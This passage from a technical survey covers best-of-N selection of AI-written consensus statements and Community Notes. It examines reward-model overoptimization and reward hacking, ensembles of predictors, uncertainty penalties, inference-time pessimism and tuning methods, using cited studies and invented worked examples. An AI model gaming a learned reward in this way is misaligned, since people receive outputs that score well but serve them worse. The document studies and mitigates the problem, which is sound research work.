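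In the follow-up, the selected notes scored lower than predicted but still beat random candidates. Their score of 0.32 was also well above the 0.24 of the best human-written notes, with the same participants and scoring. The shortfall from the prediction is therefore not evidence of overoptimization. On these figures, a designer who trusted the prediction would expect a typical selected note to qualify for display, and it would fall short of the threshold. Readers would still be better off with that note than with the alternatives tested.

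### Notes by language models on X

X has since opened Community Notes to automated writers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker used this feature to publish 1,614 notes. They used more than 108,000 ratings from the platform's contributors to compare these with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts.

In their system, one model searched for evidence, and a second decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system could then reject the note based on its links, its length or its score from a model that X provides for detecting problems such as opinionated phrasing. The description includes no best-of-N step that generates several candidate notes and ranks them by predicted approval. The study is therefore evidence about roughly N = 1 with a filter, and its results cannot confirm or refute a gap caused by selection.

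These results do show how much a language model can achieve without ranking. On average, 80% of left-leaning raters, 90% of neutral raters and 73% of right-leaning raters found a language-model note helpful. For human-written notes, the figures were 68%, 77% and 67%. In a model of individual ratings, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for raters in the center, and smaller for raters with strong views, whose approval a bridging system most needs. The model's coefficients imply that the advantage disappears at a viewpoint factor of about 0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left, though the exact points depend on the simple curve that Li and Bakker fitted.

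The field results also suggest caution about survey preferences. When the same contributor rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the language model's note won 54.4% of the rest, far below the 75.2% in the Supernotes survey. The drop can't be attributed to any one difference, because the systems were different, the survey forced people to choose, and X labels automated notes while the survey did not. Li and Bakker also warn that paid participants may respond partly to what they think a study expects.

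Raters on X often complained that a note was not needed. Ranking cannot fix this, because if a post needs no note, all 100 candidates are unnecessary. On average, raters gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of a language-model note, compared with 26% for a human-written note. Language-model notes often drew the complaint because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

A small number of operators now use automation to produce a substantial share of the notes on X. Li and Bakker say that how other writers work largely cannot be observed, so outsiders cannot tell which of them, if any, already publish the best of many candidate notes.

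## Do ensembles of predictors reduce the gap?

A single predictor's mistakes can inflate the winning statement's score, so a designer can train several predictors, called an ensemble, and be wary of high scores on which they disagree. A simple way to build an ensemble is to copy a pretrained language model several times, give each copy a new output layer with random starting values, and train all the copies on the same ratings in different random orders.

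The predictors in an ensemble learn to give similar scores to statements that resemble the rated ones. On an unusual statement they may extrapolate differently, because the ratings don't determine how to score it. If three predictors give a statement 6.5, 6.0 and 4.0, at least two of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right, since all three can make the same error.

### Three rules for combining the scores

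Let s₁, …, s_J be the group scores that J predictors give the same candidate, and let s̄ be their mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning them into one score:

- Mean: s̄ = (s₁ + … + s_J) / J
- Worst case: min(s₁, …, s_J)
- Variance penalty: s̄ − λ × [ (s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s_J − s̄)² ] / J

The weight λ sets how much disagreement lowers a candidate's score. In this invented example, each rule selects a different candidate:

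| Candidate | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.50 | 4.0 | 4.92 |
| B | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.30 | 5.2 | 5.30 |
| C | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.43 | 4.9 | 5.36 |

The mean selects A because two high scores outweigh a low one. The worst case selects B, which no predictor scores below 5.2. The variance penalty selects C, as it would for any λ between about 0.07 and 0.94. A smaller λ would select A and a larger one B. The right λ also depends on the rating scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

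A cautious rule, such as using the lowest score in the ensemble, can shrink the gap between predicted and actual approval just by lowering the predictions. If five predictors make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of their scores averages 1.16 points below a candidate's actual approval. A designer therefore has to check both whether the gap is smaller and whether people like the winning statement better.

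Taking the worst case and penalizing variance also require all the predictors to use the same scale. As with scores for different people, training on pairwise comparisons doesn't ensure this, and under the worst case the predictor with the lowest scores overall could decide every choice. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during training that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

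### How much averaging can remove

Averaging over predictors, like averaging over people, removes only the errors that they don't share. If each predictor has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their mean is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

In the normal model with N = 16, where actual approval and each predictor's error have a variance of 1, this gives:

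| Predictors | Error variance of the mean | Winner's predicted approval | Winner's actual approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, ρ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of predictors would leave a gap of 0.72, so the first five achieve most of the possible reduction. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar limit for accuracy. In its model, if each predictor is right 84% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, no ensemble can be right more than about 92% of the time.

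*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the predictors' scores alone, including how much the scores differ, cannot identify the part of the error that all the predictors share. If every predictor overrates a statement by half a point, it gets the same scores as a statement that people really like half a point more. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as ratings from people.

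For example, suppose all three predictors have learned to treat vague wording as moderation, and score a vague statement 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9. The variance is 0.007, so the penalty barely changes its score. The vague statement beats A, B and C under all three rules, however little people like it.

### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment to publicly available models. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model came from earlier work on human preferences. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. The main proxies had 44 million parameters, and N went up to 12,500. Because people who label answers often disagree, they also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed.

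At the largest N, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were wrong. In the abstract, the largest gain is 70%. The worst case and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either set of labels, but the plain mean did overoptimize with the noisy labels. One proxy that badly overrates an answer can still pull up the mean.

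That failure mattered less than it might seem. Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a reward score, which depend on where zero falls on the scale. With noisy labels, the response chosen by the ensemble mean had a higher gold score than the one chosen by a single proxy on 57.8% of prompts. The figure was 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the mean won 72.3% of the time and the variance penalty 73.8%.

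The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on the single predictor that does best in testing. Of the five proxies, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while others with lower errors did. Ensembles of four generally did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether changing the seed creates enough variety. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch with different seeds, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each version five times. For two of their tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful chatbot, the fine-tuning data consisted of human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models per size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the winners of best-of-N. These are the average scores of winning summaries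 with reward models of 3 billion parameters:

| N | Score from the model that chose the winner | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The model that chose the winner scored it 0.27 points higher than models with different pretraining did at N = 4, and 0.53 points higher at N = 64. This is the optimizer's curse in real reward models, although the comparison can show only errors that the models don't share. At N = 64, the difference was less than half as large when the comparison used models with the same pretraining. The other models' scores for the winner also kept rising, so there is no sign of overoptimization up to N = 64.

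Ensembles of five reward models chose better summaries than a single model did, especially when their members differed in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare the top-ranked of 64 summaries with an unselected one. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single model did the ranking, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90.0% for one whose members differed in pretraining.

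The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it might share the ensembles' errors. The team therefore also used PaLM-2, a general-purpose language model, as a judge. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. The advantage of different pretraining was statistically significant for summaries but not for chatbot answers.

The plain mean usually did best or nearly best in these tests, which seems to conflict with the result from Coste and colleagues. The amount of selection may explain the difference, since Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at N = 64. A system that ranks 16 or 100 statements is much closer to N = 64 than to N = 12,500.

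Combining reward models didn't remove the errors they all shared. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this with reinforcement learning rather than best-of-N. After they trained a chatbot to score well with an ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Each reward model in the ensemble had these same tendencies.

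Best-of-N can select candidates that already have the overrated feature, even though it doesn't change the language model. If 8% of candidates have the feature, there is a 74% chance that a set of 16 will contain at least one of them.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble clearly reduced overstatement of the chosen answer's score but only slightly increased how often that answer was correct. They used five reward models and language-model judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Compared with the average single judge, the ensemble reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (confidence interval 0.080 to 0.139) and raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points (0.3 to 5.8). Neither using the lowest score nor penalizing uncertainty did reliably better than taking the plain mean. The model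 writing the answers was small and solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a more capable model.

Later work also supports the finding that a new seed adds little variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models prompted to judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula for the variance of a mean, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Retraining a judge with another seed added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge.

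Combining models from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and a majority vote was right 93% of the time. A larger panel that mixed strong and weak judges was more diverse, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but slightly less accurate, at 91.5%.

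Choosing models from different families to vary the pretraining does not guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared a judge built on Google's Gemma with two built on Alibaba's Qwen. The larger Qwen judge's errors were more like the Gemma judge's than like the smaller Qwen judge's.

Families of reward models can still differ in the values they favor. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data. An ensemble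 built entirely on one family could therefore lean towards one side's values in a political dispute without any disagreement among its members to reveal it. The size of that lean for full statements is unknown, because these results come from one-word answers.

Ensembles that need less storage and compute tend to have members that share more parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten output layers on a single frozen Gemma model, reducing storage from about 90 gigabytes to 9. But if the frozen model fails to distinguish two statements, all ten output layers will too. Yu and colleagues consider ensembles impractical for best-of-N because of the computing resources they require, and look for a penalty that works with one reward model.

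### The worst predictor is not the worst-off person

Cross-group selection has to combine scores across people as well as across predictors. The worst-case rule protects against a predictor that overestimates approval, while the minimum rule protects a person who dislikes the statement. Suppose three predictors all give a statement predicted ratings of 7 for Ruth, 6.5 for Omar and 2 for Tess. Averaging across people gives a group score of 5.17 for each predictor. The lowest of these group scores is also 5.17 and their variance is zero, so applying an ensemble rule to them leaves the statement's score at 5.17 despite Tess's low predicted rating.

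The order in which the system combines the predictions matters too. Suppose two predictors score two candidates for Ruth and Tess:

| Candidate | Predictor 1: Ruth, Tess | Predictor 2: Ruth, Tess | Average the predictors, then take the lowest person | Take the lowest person, then average the predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 3 | 3, 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| E | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the predictors first selects D, while taking the lowest predicted approval within each predictor first selects E. Each predictor forecasts that somebody will dislike D, but they differ on who. Averaging first replaces these forecasts with one in which both people find D acceptable.

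The better order depends on why the predictors disagree. If one predictor is right and each is equally likely to be, the less satisfied person's expected approval of D is 3, so the system should take the minimum across people first. If both predictors make random errors around true ratings of 4.5, averaging across predictors first removes those errors and correctly selects D. The order makes no difference if the system uses the mean for both steps or the minimum for both.

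Candidate D also shows how a variance penalty can miss a serious disagreement. When the group score is the mean across people, both predictors give D a 4.5, so the variance of the group scores is zero, even though the predictors' scores for each person differ by three points. Calculating the variance separately for Ruth and Tess would reveal the disagreement.

In some ensembles, the members represent different preferences rather than uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models so that the share of models favoring an answer matches the share of people who do. Penalizing variance in such an ensemble would penalize statements that divide people, even when the predictions are accurate.

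### Objections that every predictor misses

Predictors trained on the same ratings lack the same information. Suppose a quarter of one group would object to a certain phrase, but only three people from that group rated statements containing it. There is a 42% chance that none of the three objected. If none did, the training data would not include the objection, and the predictors could all give statements with that phrase a high score for that group.

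Training each predictor on a different sample of raters would make the ensemble more sensitive to objections that only a few raters expressed, but it could not detect objections that no rater expressed. No ensemble can detect an objection that depends on facts missing from its inputs, such as a rater's industry in the Supernotes study.

An ensemble may therefore help least with the groups whose approval is hardest to predict. In the earlier example, the predictor overestimated the winner's approval by 0.21 points for the first group and 1.87 for the second, which was harder to predict. Suppose five predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.2 for the first group but 0.8 for the second, because they all rely on the same few ratings from it. Averaging the predictors reduces the first overestimate by more than half, to 0.08, but the second by only about a tenth, to 1.67.

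Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found a comparable pattern in image classifiers. When classifying faces as young or old, an ensemble of ten classifiers raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but it also widened the difference between men and women in the rate of positive classifications by 2.2 points. The ensembles often benefited the group that was already better off, and the researchers link this to differences between groups in how much the classifiers' predictions vary. Classifying faces is only an analogy for predicting approval, but the result is a reason to report an ensemble's errors separately for each group.

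We know of no published test of an ensemble on consensus statements, though one may exist. The Supernotes study uses a simulated jury, but a single predictor supplies all the jurors' ratings, so the jury is not an ensemble of predictors. A larger jury can average out differences between jurors, but it can't show how much predictions differ between predictors.

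## Do uncertainty penalties and less greedy selection reduce the gap?

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. With only one predictor, a designer can instead limit how far selection departs from what the language model usually writes, subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual candidates, or pick at random with better odds for higher scores. These methods, like cautious ensemble rules, should be judged by whether people like the selected statement better, not just by whether the gap shrinks.

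### Limiting the departure from the language model

In best-of-N, a longer list is more likely to contain a good statement, but it also gives the predictor's errors more influence, because selection can make a statement up to N times as likely. Huang and colleagues analyze this trade-off using coverage, which describes how often the language model writes the statements an ideal selector would show. For each of these statements, they divide the probability that the ideal selector shows it by the probability that the model writes it in one attempt. The coverage coefficient C is the average of these ratios over the statements the ideal selector shows. A higher C means that good statements are rarer. For example, a selector that picks at random from the best tenth of the model's output has C = 10.

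Let ε be the reward model's typical error on a scale from 0 to 1. Once N is large enough compared with C, best-of-N falls short of the ideal selector by at most about

C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.27 at N = 50, 0.19 at N = 160 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. Only the shape of this curve means anything, because of the missing constants.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow like ε√N, although an upper bound doesn't show that best-of-N gets worse on every question. In the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), while a better method could achieve order ε. For ε = 0.01, these terms are 0.046 and 0.01.

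Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee when the largest coverage ratio is small, not just the average. Suppose the ideal selector shows a common statement 90% of the time, which the model writes in 45% of attempts, and a rare compromise 10% of the time, which the model writes once in 1,000 attempts. The ratios are 2 and 100, so the largest is 100, but the average is 11.8 when each ratio is weighted by how often the ideal selector shows that statement.

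Huang and colleagues propose a method they call inference-time pessimism, which separates the length of the list from the strength of selection. A setting γ controls how cautious it is:

1. Generate N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the candidates' weights average 1, where a candidate's weight is (score − t)/γ, or zero if its score is below t.
3. Generate a new list and go through it one candidate at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M = (highest possible score − t)/γ.
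4. Show the first accepted candidate. If the list runs out, show one more candidate without any selection.

For example, suppose a language model writes only four statements, equally often, and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With enough candidates, the method shows them with these probabilities:

| γ | Threshold t | Score 0.9 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
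| 0.1 | 0.6 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

The method makes a statement at most about M times as likely as it was without selection, and M doesn't keep growing with N. For every N above a certain size, the shortfall is at most about

√C × ε + γC + ε²/γ

again leaving out constants. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts out better than this, but it cannot fall below this floor. Setting γ = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the best guarantee that any method can offer. The designer usually knows neither ε nor C, however, and has to find a good γ by testing.

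The earlier example used a predictor that is perfect except that it scores one candidate in 200, whose actual approval is average, five points too high. Under best-of-N, actual approval peaks at about 1.77 near N = 40 and falls to 0.02 at N = 1,000. With γ = 0.1, inference-time pessimism settles at about 1.54 for very long lists, because it selects an overscored statement only 20% of the time. This makes it much safer than best-of-N when N is badly chosen, though somewhat worse when N is chosen well.

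Huang and colleagues tested inference-time pessimism on the school math problems of GSM8K, using the language model Phi-3-Mini with N = 8,192. With the weak reward model OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with unselected answers, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With ARMO, a much better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and inference-time pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the comparison used the best γ for each case. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong answers favor best-of-N, because the average and largest coverage ratios are then the same. Approval comes in degrees, so their method might have a larger advantage on statements, but these experiments didn't test that.

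### Penalizing unusual text

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the text into a long list of internal numbers, called features. Yu and colleagues train a smaller network to reproduce these features, using answers that the language model ordinarily writes. The copy is accurate for answers like those and less accurate for unusual ones, so its error can serve as a penalty. They call this method caution:

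adjusted score = score − λ × (squared distance between the copy and the features)

Training the copy requires questions but no human ratings. Yu and colleagues trained it only on GSM8K answers, then tested it on GSM8K and on two harder sets of problems. These are the accuracies at N = 512:

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
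| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented the decline and also raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, compared with 79.3% for the reward model alone. On the harder tasks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the answer whose features were easiest to reproduce. That result reflects the reward model's poor performance on those tasks as much as the quality of the penalty.

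The features have to come from the reward model. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. A more powerful copying network did slightly worse than most of the simple ones, because it learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers as well as typical ones.

In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format, which they think is probably why the penalty flagged it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from checking the format, which a simple rule could also do.

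Statements for divided groups have no standard format, and what counts as unusual depends on the language model that wrote the training examples. A vague statement made of stock phrases would probably be easy to reproduce and so get a low penalty. If the predictor overrates vagueness, this method might make the problem worse by penalizing more specific alternatives.

### Drawing candidates at random

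Soft best-of-N selects each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With β = 5, candidates that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have chances of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%.

In the model with independent normal errors, soft selection shrinks the gap but also lowers actual approval. With 1,000 candidates and β = 1, predicted approval averages about 2.0 and actual approval about 1.0, compared with 4.58 and 2.29 under best-of-N. A higher score always means higher expected approval in that model, so choosing any statement other than the top-scoring one lowers expected approval.

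Soft selection helps when the highest scores are misleading, as with the one faulty candidate in 200. On a very long list, the best β gives actual approval of about 0.69, compared with 0.02 for best-of-N with 1,000 candidates, but this is less than half of what inference-time pessimism achieves. The weights grow exponentially with the score, so a β high enough to separate good statements from average ones also gives an extreme outlier an enormous advantage.

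*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection in simulated robot tasks with N = 75. With a well-chosen β, it raised the share of tasks completed safely by only 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points over best-of-N. No single β worked best for every type of error.

### Is overoptimization inevitable?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Despite its title, the theorem allows actual quality to keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger. It rules out more than one change of direction.

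According to Khalaf and colleagues, overoptimization occurs if, across all possible candidates, actual quality rises with predicted score at the low end and falls with it at the high end. The value of N beyond which quality starts to fall can be below 1, in which case any selection does harm.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose people approve of exactly those statements that rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99. Best-of-N then selects an approved statement 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 63% at N = 100, so approval changes direction twice. The theorem holds for best-of-N if actual approval changes direction at most once as rank increases. Without that assumption, a designer who sees approval fall can't be sure it will keep falling.

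### Tuning with actual ratings

Khalaf and colleagues also propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the setting at which actual quality peaks. It needs a set of candidates with both a predicted score and a true one. The algorithm converts the predicted scores to ranks, then calculates how average quality would change if selection became slightly stronger. For best-of-N, it looks for the N at which

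∫₀¹ a(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

where a(u) is the average actual approval of candidates at rank u. Increasing N makes a candidate more likely to win if its rank is above e^(−1/N), and less likely if its rank is below. At the peak, the two effects on approval cancel out. For soft selection, the peak comes when score and actual approval are no longer correlated among the statements that the system shows.

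According to the formula, the ratings that matter are those of the candidates that gain from a longer list, which are the top 6% at N = 16 and the top 1% at N = 100. If people rated 1,000 randomly chosen candidates, only about ten would be in that top 1%, and each would need enough raters from both sides for a reliable group score. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a larger reward model as the judge to make tuning affordable. Tuning would then find the setting that is best by that judge's scores, including any errors the judge shares with the predictor.

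They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which picks the highest scorer from a list of random length. The length is one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 15, the list has 16 candidates on average and between 9 and 24 about 96% of the time. This method very closely approximates soft selection from an unlimited list, which gives the highest predicted score for a given KL divergence from the language model. Setting μ too high still causes overoptimization.

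In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a gold model and used them to rank up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels. When best-of-N made the gold score rise and then fall, tuning kept all three methods at or near the peak. The best setting was to do no selection at all if the reward model always disagreed with the gold model.

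### Adjusting the caution to each question

HedgeTune finds one setting for a whole set of questions. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts how greedy selection is for each question, based on the highest predicted scores among its candidates. When many candidates score close to the maximum, which the paper calls a "heavy tail", selecting harder gains little and adds risk, so the method becomes more cautious. When high scores are rare, weak selection would probably miss them, so the method becomes greedier. In catastrophic Goodhart, "heavy tail" instead refers to errors that are occasionally enormous.

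With scores from 0 to 1 in descending order, the method takes the top K, where K is about √N, and calculates

κ = average of ln[ (1 − s₍K+1₎) / (1 − sᵢ) ] over the top K scores

It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ across questions, and draws a candidate with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) × β × score]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes soft selection. At α = 2, the weights are linear in the score.

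If the top five of 16 candidates score 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.90, κ is 1.30 and, with κ₀ = 0.5, α is 1.72. If they score 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50, κ is 0.14 and α is 1.21, so selection is greedier. Changing only the 0.60 to 0.999 raises κ to 1.63. The method therefore also selects less greedily when one candidate has an extreme score, as a faulty candidate might. But it uses only predicted scores, so it can't distinguish a list of overrated statements from a list of good ones.

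Its most cautious setting can be close to choosing at random. For the four candidates that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with β = 5, linear weights give selection chances of 34%, 28%, 22% and 16%. Unlike inference-time pessimism, the formula has no threshold that excludes low-scoring candidates.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with N up to 1,024 on math and multiple-choice questions. They report that it avoided the decline seen with best-of-N and reached higher accuracy than inference-time pessimism. Results were similar on general requests judged by a reward model. They warn that κ can be noisy when N is below 50. That would be a problem for the 16 candidates in the DeepMind study but less so for the 100 in Supernotes.

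### What a penalty can cost a group

None of these experiments measured approval across groups. An invented example with three statements and two equally weighted groups, rating from 1 to 7, shows how a penalty might affect it. Uncertainty is the typical size of the prediction error, and the penalized score is the mean prediction minus twice the mean uncertainty.

| Statement | Prediction (groups 1, 2) | Uncertainty (groups 1, 2) | Mean prediction | Penalized score | Mean actual approval |
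|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.8, 4.8 | 0.2, 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Overrated | 6.2, 6.0 | 1.0, 1.6 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| New compromise | 5.6, 5.6 | 0.6, 1.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Adding the penalty makes the system select the familiar statement instead of the overrated one, which raises actual approval from 3.9 to 4.7. People would have liked the new compromise much better, but changing the penalty's strength doesn't get it selected. Any multiplier below 1.3 selects the overrated statement, and any above 1.3 selects the familiar one.

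The compromise loses because the system predicts the second group's approval poorly. If the uncertainties for that group were as low as for the first (0.2, 1.0 and 0.6), the compromise would win at any multiplier between 1.25 and 2. More ratings from the second group could therefore change which statement wins, even if every prediction stayed the same.

Under the mean rule, the uncertainty penalty puts a group at a disadvantage when predictions are most uncertain for statements about that group's particular concerns, perhaps because few people in the training data rated similar statements. If a group is equally hard to predict on every statement, it isn't at a disadvantage, because the penalty lowers all the scores equally.

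Limiting how far selection can depart from the language model can have a similar drawback. In the example with one faulty candidate in 200, inference-time pessimism makes any statement at most about 40 times as likely as it is under the language model. If the language model writes a compromise once in 1,000 attempts, the method can select it at most about 4% of the time, however much both groups would like it.

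Soft selection doesn't single out unusual statements in this way, but it doesn't correct unequal predictions either. In the earlier two-group model with normal errors, halving the strength of selection would halve each group's overestimate and its actual gain in approval. The second group's overestimate would still be about nine times the first group's.

### Separate penalties for each group

A designer could use a different multiplier for each group. With 2.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, the new compromise wins with 4.50, against 4.45 for each of the others. But a lower multiplier gives less protection to the group whose approval the system is most likely to overestimate. Suppose a fourth statement has predictions of 5.6 and 6.4, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 1.6. With a multiplier of 2 for both groups, it scores 4.1 and loses to the familiar statement. With the separate multipliers,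 it scores 5.2 and wins, even if the second group dislikes it.

Under the minimum rule, subtracting each group's uncertainty penalty before taking the minimum makes the group with the larger uncertainty look like the less satisfied one more often. This gives the poorly predicted group more influence, but it also means that the least reliable predictions decide the choice more often.

### Asking people when the predictions are uncertain

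Instead of penalizing statements with uncertain predictions, the system could collect ratings for them. In the example, suppose nine people from the second group rate both the overrated statement and the new compromise before the system chooses. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 around the group's average, the average of nine ratings has a typical error of 0.5.

Suppose these averages are 3.6 for the overrated statement and 5.7 for the compromise. Combining them with the predictions, weighted by their precision, gives estimates of 3.8 and 5.7, each with an uncertainty just under 0.5. With a multiplier of 2 for both groups, the penalized scores are now 4.6 for the compromise, 4.2 for the familiar statement and 3.5 for the overrated one, so eighteen ratings are enough to select the statement that people like most.

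The Habermas Machine already does something similar, because participants in most sessions ranked several statements before the system chose a winner. But it asked for these rankings routinely, whether or not its predictions were uncertain. The calculation here also assumes that the nine people are typical of their group and that the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If the predictor overrates a vague statement for everyone but its estimated uncertainty is low, the system won't ask people about that statement.

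## How can the gap be measured and N be chosen?

A designer can find out how actual approval changes with N by having people rate one pool of candidates and calculating the whole curve from their ratings. This is cheaper than running a separate experiment at each N.

### One pool of ratings for every N

Suppose a system generates n candidates for a question and people rate all of them. Any N of these candidates form a list that the system could have produced. The designer can therefore take every possible list of N, find the candidate that would have won, and average the winners' actual approval. A formula gives this average directly. Sort the candidates by predicted approval from lowest to highest, and let aᵢ be the actual approval of the i-th. The average is the sum over all i of

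aᵢ × C(i−1, N−1) / C(n, N)

C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N candidates from n. The i-th candidate wins only if the other N − 1 all come from the i − 1 candidates below it, which can happen in C(i−1, N−1) ways.

Suppose five candidates have predicted approval of 3.5, 4.2, 4.8, 5.4 and 6.1, and actual approval of 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 5.5 and 4.5, in the same order:

| N | Weights on the five candidates | Predicted approval | Actual approval | Gap |
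|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.80 | 4.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.44 | 4.85 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 5.76 | 4.85 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 5.96 | 4.70 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.10 | 4.50 | 1.60 |

Actual approval is highest at N = 2 and N = 3, then falls while predicted approval keeps rising. A real measurement would average such curves over many questions.

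Nakano, Hilton and colleagues derived the formula in *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. To predict how much people would like the best of N answers, they used a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of human ratings. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to N = 64, but the researchers expected it to be too optimistic at large enough N, because selection would eventually favor answers that this model overrated too. Gao and colleagues used the same formula for their curves, also with scores from a model, but it works for any number attached to each candidate, including a human rating. Every list of N drawn from the pool is a fair sample of what the language model writes, so the average is unbiased.

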